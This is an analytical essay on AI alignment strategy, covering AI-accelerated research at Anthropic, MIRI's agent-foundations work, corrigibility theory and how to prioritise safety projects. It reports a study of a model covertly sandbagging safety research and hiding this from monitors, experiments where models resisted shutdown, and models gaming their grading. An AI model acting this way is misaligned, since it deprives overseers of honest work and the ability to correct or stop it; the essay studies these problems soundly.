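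However, speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally may not be enough. Suppose alignment needs twenty more years of work at the old pace, and dangerous AGI needs ten. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment will take ten years and dangerous AGI five, so the AGI still comes first. Governments, which don't speed up, will have five fewer years to respond. Christiano's case works only if alignment was already on course to finish in time or if it gains more from AI than capabilities research does.

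Kosoy suspected that AI would help alignment research less than capabilities research, which makes AI more dangerous. Capabilities researchers can easily state many of their goals as numbers, such as a test score, and use them to train an AI. Progress in alignment might be much harder to define.

### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had enough experience to test some of this. In September, Anthropic published measurements that included the share of its AI research and development done by AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so it depends heavily on one AI's opinion of another's role.

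If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took none of people's time, and they did the rest no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because it may not do its own share as well as they would have.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the speed directly. Its team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October with internal data on Anthropic's models and training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR used scores on Anthropic's own index of tasks with checkable answers to compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace before. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the central estimate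 at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica noted that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but was very unsure of that figure. On a simple reading, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. This leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. Some answers in informal polls were as high as 12 times, but METR largely discounted them.

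Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic was also more cautious about its estimate in public than in private. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that the company believed AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of its report that the overall speed-up was more than double. METR calculated from the report's figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

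So at least one leading company is near the point Christiano used as a marker, where AI doubles the pace of AI research. AI got there by doing ordinary research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to a career, in which new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude tried to pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. METR found that AI had still not carried out major, high-impact training work independently.

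AI progress more broadly also looks more like a change of pace than a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This gives some support to Kosoy's idea of spurts, since a new technique seems to have sped up progress. But several companies adopted the technique, as Christiano would expect, and none gained a decisive lead from it.

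Google DeepMind gave a different account. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The company may have changed its mind, AI may have become more useful in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard than the October report.

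A company can also speed up its staff's work much more than its overall progress, because people still have to wait for experiments. Suppose human work takes 60% of a project's time and computer runs take 40%. If AI makes the human work five times as fast, the project takes 52% as long, so it goes only 1.9 times as fast. Even instant human work could not make it more than 2.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a similar guess, that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take ten times the productivity gain it observed, or work about forty times as fast, which Redwood's author found hard to believe.

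If waiting for experiments limits progress this much, it also makes a jump to superintelligence within weeks less likely. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If one company kept doubling its pace while its rivals didn't, it would pull away from them, and Christiano's picture of many actors with similar AIs would become less accurate.

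### Has safety research kept up?

Anthropic's index doesn't measure alignment research, which is what matters most for Christiano's case. The best result in his favour is Anthropic's experiment in which copies of Claude did far better than two people on a training problem. This was real alignment research, done by an AI that was nowhere near able to take over the world. But success on the problem was measured by a score, so the result also fits Kosoy's suspicion that AI helps most where researchers can state their goal as a number.

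In a more worrying finding, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as making AI more capable.

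The model therefore completed almost 40% fewer items for safety than for capabilities. If AI companies relied on such a model for both, it would advance capabilities more than safety. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so the gap is avoidable. But the newer model had the larger gap, which grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. The result doesn't show that the model was trying to keep humans from controlling AI. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. But the model instead kept working and hid how little it was trying, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

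This is close to the failure Kosoy warned about, since the model had abilities that it didn't use. It also counts against Christiano's expectation that training would weed out AIs that hold back, at least on work that training doesn't reward directly. On the other hand, it fits Christiano's argument against Yudkowsky that people could study deceptive behaviour in advance, while AIs were still bad at it. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem, measured it and published the result without anyone having died.

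METR's reviews of Anthropic explain why there was still room for such mistakes. On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

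This supports half of Christiano's 2022 forecast. AIs did become useful for research, including some alignment research, before they could overpower humanity. For modest kinds of help, that answers Yudkowsky's claim that a useful helper would already be lethally dangerous. The other half of the forecast, that this period would be long and productive enough to make the next AIs safe, looks much less certain. The protection METR described weakens with every improvement in capabilities, and those improvements are coming faster.

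### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worried most that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for actually helping people, and he thought the models were learning to game the grading.

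Much of this was already in Christiano's 2022 post, though some LessWrong readers may take it as a victory for Yudkowsky. Christiano never believed that a gradual takeoff would make the world safe by itself. He wrote that there was a good chance powerful AIs would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this might look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist. He also thought there was probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI maximize.

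The warning is relevant to his claim that aligned AIs can reduce the danger in time. He would presumably not call the risk high if he expected enough help from alignment research, public demonstrations and the use of free energy. That help may still be worthwhile, since the risk could be even higher without it, but he evidently doesn't think anyone can count on it.

The warning weakens the hope that governments can take their time. Christiano preferred ordinary influence on policy to an AI company's overwhelming power, but Congress has often needed about three years to pass much less difficult laws. The warning doesn't undermine his argument about takeoff speed, because three years fits a forecast of years rather than decades, and a takeover could come at the end of a smooth rise in capabilities. It also doesn't show that he was wrong to call pivotal acts misguided. A company whose AI has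 learned to game its grading is in a bad position to trust that AI with a pivotal act, because the operators would be judging its preparations by the same kind of score.

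## What has long-run alignment theory delivered?

A company whose AI has learned to game its grading needs another way to tell what the AI is trying to do, and long-run alignment theory might eventually provide one. Researchers try to understand what an intelligent agent is, how it can reason about a world that contains it, and when it would keep pursuing the goal its makers gave it. They want answers that hold for any design, including those nobody has built yet.

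MIRI calls its version of this work agent foundations, and published its first agenda for it in 2014. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the aim as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he couldn't see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that any student could then learn. Soares thought that people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and about "aiming" an AI at a task. He hoped the theory would let the people building an aligned AGI see the problem clearly, though he didn't expect anyone to learn directly from it how to build one.

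### Betting on unproved theorems

MIRI's best-known result is about uncertainty in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin toss that nobody has seen but badly for a calculation that nobody has done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone without time to do the calculation should give 7 a probability of about 10%. An AI that tries to predict what its own program or a successor's will do has the same problem, because what a program does is also a mathematical fact.

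The solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at the probability it gives the statement. It trades with programs that must choose their trades reasonably quickly, while a theorem prover slowly publishes proofs. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit, and the main theorem is that a computer program can be a logical inductor.

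The reasoner has to reason well to avoid losing money to traders. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price has to settle down. If the reasoner kept paying 30 cents for shares in claims like "this digit of pi is a 7", a trader could sell it those shares and pay out $1 only about one time in ten, making 20 cents a share on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to compute the digits.

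In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed twelve properties that people had wanted in a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient. They designed theirs to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed from those two. One of the ten is that the reasoner expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

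That is a lot to get from one definition, but Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to select which questions are worth working on, and most of its guarantees apply only after an unknown and possibly enormous amount of time. The theory also describes only an agent's beliefs and doesn't address its goals.

### Agents inside their own world

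MIRI argued in 2017 that traditional decision theory's picture of an agent fails for an AI. The theory treats an agent as acting on the world from outside it, like someone playing a video game, but an AI runs on hardware that is part of the world. Other agents might read its code or run copies of it.

Being able to read each other's code can help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each can read the other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they will cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both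 programs cooperate". The system can prove that if there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so the programs do cooperate. Neither would cooperate with a program that always defects. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper by Andrew Critch that extends the result to programs with limited time to search for proofs.

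Löb's theorem also causes one of the main obstacles in this field. Consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs of what each choice would get it. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing, it takes the $5. The proof contains no mistake, because in logic "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. The theorem means that the agent can find such a proof, because finding it would make the statement true.

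To avoid this, the agent would need rules for counterlogicals, which here means suppositions that contradict its own program. Nobody has agreed on any such rules, and MIRI's own decision theories don't supply them. Under functional decision theory, for instance, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its reasoning at once, but the theory assumes that the agent can work out what would follow from each choice.

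### The off switch

Corrigibility is the part of the theory that a limited pivotal act depends on most directly. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a simple version with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function (a score for outcomes that the agent tries to maximize) that would make the agent meet five requirements. The agent should shut down when its operators press the button. It should not prevent them from pressing it or cause them to press it. It should build only agents that also obey the button. Otherwise, it should get on with its work.

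An obvious design gives the agent its usual score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will pay to prevent a press if the reward is too low, and will pay to cause one if the reward is too high. For illustration, suppose the usual work is worth 100 and the operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up 1 point's worth of work, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. If *q* is the chance of a press, *k* the cost of interfering and *c* the reward for shutting down, the agent expects

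(1 − *q*)(100 − *k*) + *qc*

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage a press | Encourage a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **89.1** | 9.9 |
| 100 | **100** | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | **189.9** |

Only the middle reward makes the agent leave the button alone. If the reward is too high and the agent can't reach the button itself, it may do something terrible to make its operators press it.

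Matching the reward to the value of the work makes the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to repair a broken one, or to give its successors one if that takes any effort. Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for manipulation would help, because the agent would still have an incentive to influence its operators and would look for methods the penalties didn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They left the problem "wide-open".

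The formal search has since made some progress. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the requirements across a broad class of environments, including some where the agent can rewrite its own rewards. It instead proposes several reward functions, ranked so that deferring to the operators always outweighs the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for any goal, in which an agent that accepts a correction gets the reward it would have expected if it could have refused without penalty. But both results are about agents whose goals are known exactly, and developers still can't give a trained AI a goal they have written down.

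The philosopher David Thorstad thinks theorists have overstated the shutdown problem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that staying switched on may help an agent achieve one of its goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. He also argues that a global catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent about to cause one might have reasons to accept shutdown.

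Thorstad also examines a theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad responds with the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog's preferences depend on whether its owner has asked, and an AI's might too. This is a good answer to the requirement that an agent obey a shutdown request, but a weaker answer to the requirement that it not prevent the request, since a dog like that may learn to eat things where its owner can't see.

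The experiments Thorstad discusses are hard to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers instructed them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how to comply.

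Thorstad points out that nothing important was at stake and that the models were only finishing a job. But the theory predicts resistance in this case, because an agent with unfinished work has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. An AI in the middle of a pivotal act would have much left to do. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to collect more evidence by adding shutdown requests at different points in recordings of AI agents doing ordinary tasks.

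### The programme of 2017

In its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI rated its own progress in each area of the early theory from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors, which includes corrigibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
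| Specifying what the AI should value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest scores are in the two areas closest to making an AI do what people want. MIRI did best on questions about how agents think, which are easier to turn into mathematics.

That year MIRI also began a programme to find new foundations for AI. Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts an enormous number of values little by little until the system performs well. Nobody designs the system's internal workings, so they are hard to understand. MIRI wanted methods as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. MIRI had expected this problem for some time. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very unlike anything people would design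 for safety. The guess proved good, so MIRI's alternative would have to catch up with a method that already worked.

In 2018 Soares was optimistic about MIRI's research, for which it was hiring engineers and keeping the technical details private. He wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would lead to ways of attacking the whole list of basic alignment problems. The basic problems he meant were those of aligning an AGI for limited tasks, not for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), so at MIRI the long-run theory was partly preparation for a pivotal act.

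That optimism lasted about two years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped the project partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI also kept working on its older agent foundations problems, and only later turned mainly to policy.

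### What the failure is evidence of

Yudkowsky takes MIRI's experience as a sign that alignment is extremely hard, though he doesn't think it is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. For decades, builders of neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid where a very simple one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better. Alignment may have equally simple answers, but he expects that people will have to find them without decades of trial and error.

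Christiano thinks one small group's failure is weak evidence about how hard alignment is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he guessed that MIRI would also make little progress on most problems that established fields solve routinely. He thought Yudkowsky tended to go from "this won't be easy" to "this won't work", and from the flaws of one version of an idea to pessimism about every version that future researchers might try. He agreed that alignment could still be very hard. Researchers usually choose problems that look just within reach, but people work on alignment because it matters, so there is no guarantee that they can solve it.

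How strongly MIRI's failure suggests that alignment is very hard depends on how likely MIRI was to succeed if alignment were fairly easy. Suppose someone initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, and gives MIRI a 1% chance of success if alignment is very hard. If MIRI had a 30% chance in the easy case, its failure lowers the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 41%. If it had an 80% chance, the probability falls to 17%. Christiano has a low opinion of MIRI's abilities, so he naturally draws a weaker conclusion from its failure than Yudkowsky, who rates those abilities higher.

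Outsiders can do little to settle this, because MIRI never published most of the research that failed. The published work supports a position between the two views. Logical induction shows that a handful of people can solve an old problem in a few years. Corrigibility was wide open in 2015, and ten years later there were several partial constructions, some of them from people outside MIRI. Alignment theory therefore seems hard and neglected rather than hopeless, though researchers may have less than ten years left to work on it.

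### Theory outside MIRI

John Wentworth set out his programme in a 2021 LessWrong post called *The Plan*, which he has updated every year. He proposed to clear up the basic confusions about agents and then build an AI that learns human values, and gave this a better than even chance of working in time. By 2022 he had changed the second step to learning to read an AI's internal concepts and then choosing one of them as its goal.

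This works only if an AI's concepts match people's. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have studied when two minds must end up with the same concept. Suppose you flip a bent coin 10,000 times. You can estimate the coin's bias to within about 1.4 percentage points from either half of the flips, and once you know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other. They call a concept with both properties, like the bias here, a natural latent. They proved that if two agents make the same predictions and each has a natural latent for the same data, each agent's concept determines the other's, at least approximately. This is because a concept that can be worked out from either half alone must be part of what the halves have in common, and the other agent's concept has to account for everything the halves share.

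Human values are a much harder case than a bent coin. Wentworth and Lorell still need practical ways to find natural latents inside a large network, and nobody has shown that the things people care about most are natural latents.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to prove theorems guaranteeing that an agent will learn to do well by its user's standards. Such theorems usually assume that the truth is one of the hypotheses the agent considers, which is unrealistic because the world is far more complicated than any agent in it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, drops this assumption. A hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on red, which wins a third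 of the time, because a bet on black might win two-thirds of the time or never.

MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism some of its most interesting public work of 2020 because it seemed to apply to many problems, including decision theory and agents embedded in the world. Kosoy and Appel have since proved limits on how much an infra-Bayesian agent loses while it is learning, but they don't yet have efficient algorithms for agents as general as today's AI. Kosoy's PreDCA proposal relies on the part of the theory that deals with physical worlds. In the original version of that part, an agent could never prefer that a computation not happen, so it couldn't object to a simulation of someone suffering, for example. Kosoy recognised this as a serious problem, and other researchers have since worked on versions without it.

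The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, first worked on how to train an AI to report what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond while its operators watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone and still report that it is safe, because training rewarded it for reporting what the operators would believe. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

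ARC now looks for explanations of what a network does that are less strict than proofs. If it could explain why the reports are normally right, it might notice when a report that looks normal has a different cause, such as a picture in front of the camera. In 2025 it published a conjecture about when such explanations exist. For example, a circuit might scramble strings of 30 bits without losing information. About a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit scrambles them at random, about a thousand of their outputs will too. If none do, that is almost certainly not a coincidence. ARC conjectured that a fast program could check a short explanation for every circuit where none do, while accepting false explanations for at most 1% of random circuits.

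Proving the conjecture would show that explanations exist and that people could check them, but not how to find one for a network with billions of parameters. ARC's researchers regard finding explanations as a major obstacle. The conjecture is at least precise enough for an AI to try to prove, unlike the $5 and $10 problem.

### Could a small team check its own work?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, believes MIRI made a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong mathematics. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) argues that MIRI's plan of about 2013, for a small team to build a world-altering "friendly" AI, was bad even if alignment was easy. People usually defend the plan by saying that nobody knew then how hard alignment would be, which doesn't answer Dai's objection.

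Dai's most original objection is about "illegible" safety problems, which people don't notice or can't easily understand. A small team was very unlikely to find them all in time, so a careful team would never have been sure enough to switch the AI on, and the plan would have been pointless. A team that did switch it on would have been reckless. Dai also objected that the plan depended on Yudkowsky's own theory of ethics, would have given a few people enormous power, and lacked everyone else's consent. Dai thought it had encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

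Steven Byrnes replied with what he called a mixture of his honest opinion and devil's advocacy. He agreed that most of these problems were terrible but thought they were unavoidable, because somebody would build superintelligence eventually. He argued that a large international project would also rely on doubtful ethics and overlook hidden problems, and that Dai would have to compare MIRI's plan with something better to show that the plan was bad. Byrnes also doubted that the plan had caused much racing, since DeepMind's founders probably expected MIRI to fail.

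Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who would then work on alignment. Byrnes pointed out that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them might only bring the danger sooner.

Other readers disputed the history. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and had understood their plan as making technical progress, building the field and improving the judgment of the people who would make important decisions. Dai had first written that MIRI meant to "take over the world", and changed the wording after this discussion. But somebody found a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky explained why the institute existed: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." So the plan Dai described seems to have been real at the time, even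 if MIRI had dropped it before Habryka knew its staff well.

Habryka thought MIRI deserved credit for ending the 2017 programme. Carl Shulman, another researcher, had predicted years earlier that a good team would set high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe, and Habryka saw MIRI's decision as an example. The example is only partial, because MIRI gave up on research that was going slowly. It never had to reject a finished design that seemed to work, which is the situation Dai was worried about.

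Another commenter said they would probably want a team to go ahead if it really had a solution, had checked it repeatedly and had found a moral way to govern its use. Dai answered that nobody should trust such checks from a small team working fast and in secret. Cryptographers publish security proofs for anyone to attack, and sometimes discover years later that a proof relied on a false assumption, although their subject is much simpler than alignment. The commenter thought this argument went too far, since experts do build systems that are secure against particular kinds of attack. Dai would have been more comfortable with a solution that thousands of first-rate researchers had examined for years or decades.

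Having more people check a design can greatly raise the chance of finding every flaw. Suppose a design has ten hidden flaws, any of which would be fatal. A team with an independent 80% chance of finding each flaw has only an 11% chance of finding all ten. If public review raises the chance for each flaw to 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. Wentworth and Lorell benefited from public review in 2025, when two other researchers showed that one of their published proofs was wrong. They then proved a similar result with a different measure of error.

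The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 support Dai's warning but also count against the remedy. Some of the most closely studied systems had flaws that people missed through years of public review. If AI can find problems that human experts can't, even a long and open review by humans may not be enough to approve a superintelligence. Byrnes would probably add that no project will get decades for such a review unless somebody first ends the race.

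### Finding problems that nobody had seen

Much of the theory produced so far clarifies what can go wrong. MIRI's 2018 list of its achievements included early descriptions of corrigibility and other problems alongside its theorems. The shutdown paper is useful mainly because it shows why an obvious solution fails. Cederborg's work likewise shows why one version of CEV fails.

Dai has argued elsewhere that making an illegible problem obvious is almost as good as solving it. A company's leaders may wait for a solution to a serious problem if they can see it, but they will go ahead if they can't. Researchers and funders are also likely to neglect problems they don't understand. On this view, theorists can do a lot of good without producing a design for a safe AI.

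This depends on leaders being willing to wait. Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in 2015, and every leading company has kept building more capable agents since. Developers can now test their models for the problem, which they could not have done without knowing what to look for, but testing does not make them stop building.

Theorists may also find problems that real AIs don't have. An agent that maximizes a known utility function is a simplification, and Thorstad's objections show how much can depend on that simplification. Some of the solutions designed for such an agent also make an AI worse at its job. Experiments can show whether today's models have these problems, but not whether much more capable ones will.

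Long-run alignment theory has identified problems and, with logical induction, solved one of them. It hasn't achieved the goal of MIRI's 2017 programme, which was to give developers a kind of AI they could understand and align. Its results are useful to both sides of the debate, because even a team that plans only a limited act has to know which flaws to look for before it switches on its AI.

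## How should effort be divided between ambitious projects and incremental research?

Most people who want to reduce the danger from AI will never run an AGI project or negotiate a treaty. They have one career or a limited amount of money to give away, so they have to choose between a project that would greatly reduce that danger if it worked and a smaller one that they can probably finish.

### Asking whether a project is pivotal

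Arbital advises people to concentrate on pivotal acts and on preventing existential catastrophes, partly because people find the hard problems frightening and "bounce off" them to easier ones. For example, a researcher trying to describe an AI that can rewrite itself and provably keep its goals has no idea whether any progress is possible, while one proposing a paper on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker knows from the start that the paper will get written.

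Researchers can nearly always argue that an easier problem is remotely relevant to the fate of the world, as with the paper on self-driving trucks. A funder who accepts such arguments will end up accepting whatever projects would have looked attractive anyway, and paying for ordinary academic research that universities would have done without the money. Arbital also says that hugely important problems will probably stay neglected when something, often a conceptual barrier, keeps people away. Someone who looks for large changes may therefore find good projects that nobody has started.

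One objection to working on the hard problem is that it may be too hard. Arbital replies that this wouldn't make the easy paper worth writing, because some other neglected project may be both important and feasible. That's true, but it also means that importance alone is not enough reason to work on a problem.

Paul Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act but largely shares this diagnosis. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people choose the most tractable research without being picky about which problems it helps with. The two sides disagree about whether asking "is it pivotal?" is the right way to stop researchers from drifting towards easy work.

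MIRI now believes that only a worldwide halt can prevent disaster. On that view, a law that made AI companies slightly more careful would achieve very little.

### Ten small gains or one large one

The case for incremental work starts from the fact that ten projects that each raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point achieve as much as one project that raises it by ten. If a researcher has a 5% chance of making the ten-point change, the expected gain is half a point. A one-point change that is sure to work is then twice as good, although in Arbital's terms it is desirable rather than pivotal. Judging projects only by how much they would achieve if they worked leaves out this difference in probability. Arbital's defence, again, is that nobody has solid figures for the gains or the probabilities.

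Small gains don't always add up. Ten monitoring tools that all catch the same careless AI are worth little more than one. Other gains multiply. Suppose humanity faces ten independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being fatal. The chance of surviving all ten is about 0.1%. A team that solves the first problem raises this to about 0.2%. If other people then solve the next eight, a team that solves the tenth raises the chance from 50% to 100%. Both teams double the chance of survival, and the second adds more percentage points only because it came last.

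Incremental work can be worthwhile even when things look nearly hopeless, provided enough other people do their share. If only three of the ten problems will ever be solved, the chance rises to only 0.8%. A single change that removed or postponed all the dangers at once would be far better.

### Counting in log odds

In April 2022, when he thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in a way that fits this example. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are

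ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A 50% chance has log odds of 0, and a 1% chance about −4.6. Yudkowsky counted in bits, each of which doubles the odds and so adds about 0.69 to the log odds. He called the bits "dignity" because he thought humanity would probably die but could at least die after a better attempt. He meant the name to discourage wishful thinking, since people can add to humanity's dignity without persuading themselves that it will survive.

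The same gain in log odds is worth very different amounts in percentage points, depending on where the world starts.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after a gain of 0.1 in log odds | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 |

When the chance is 1%, a project of this size raises it by a tenth of a percentage point, and raising it to 50% would take 46 independent projects of the same size. This is why pessimists look for larger changes. Arbital's example of a pivotal change, from 10% to 90%, is about 110 times as large on the same scale as its example of a merely desirable one, from 50% to 51%.

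People who are less pessimistic have less need for one big change. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Ten independent projects that each added 0.1 to the natural log-odds of avoiding both would raise the remaining 75% chance to 89%, but would raise a 1% chance to only 2.7%.

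Yudkowsky applied the curve to his own work. He had worked hardest, and to some degree burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where effort makes the most difference. By 2022 he felt he could try a little less hard.

### The danger of counting on luck

If two projects have known effects, log odds and percentages rank them in the same order. The advice to maximise log odds is more useful when people don't know how good their chances are.

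Yudkowsky and Christiano both reject the argument that, because nothing will help if alignment is hard, people who think the world is nearly doomed might as well assume it is easy in whatever way their project requires. Christiano argued that even if alignment turns out to be easy, a person who reasons like this will probably have guessed wrong about how. Yudkowsky added that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If a plan needs three, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is less than 1%.

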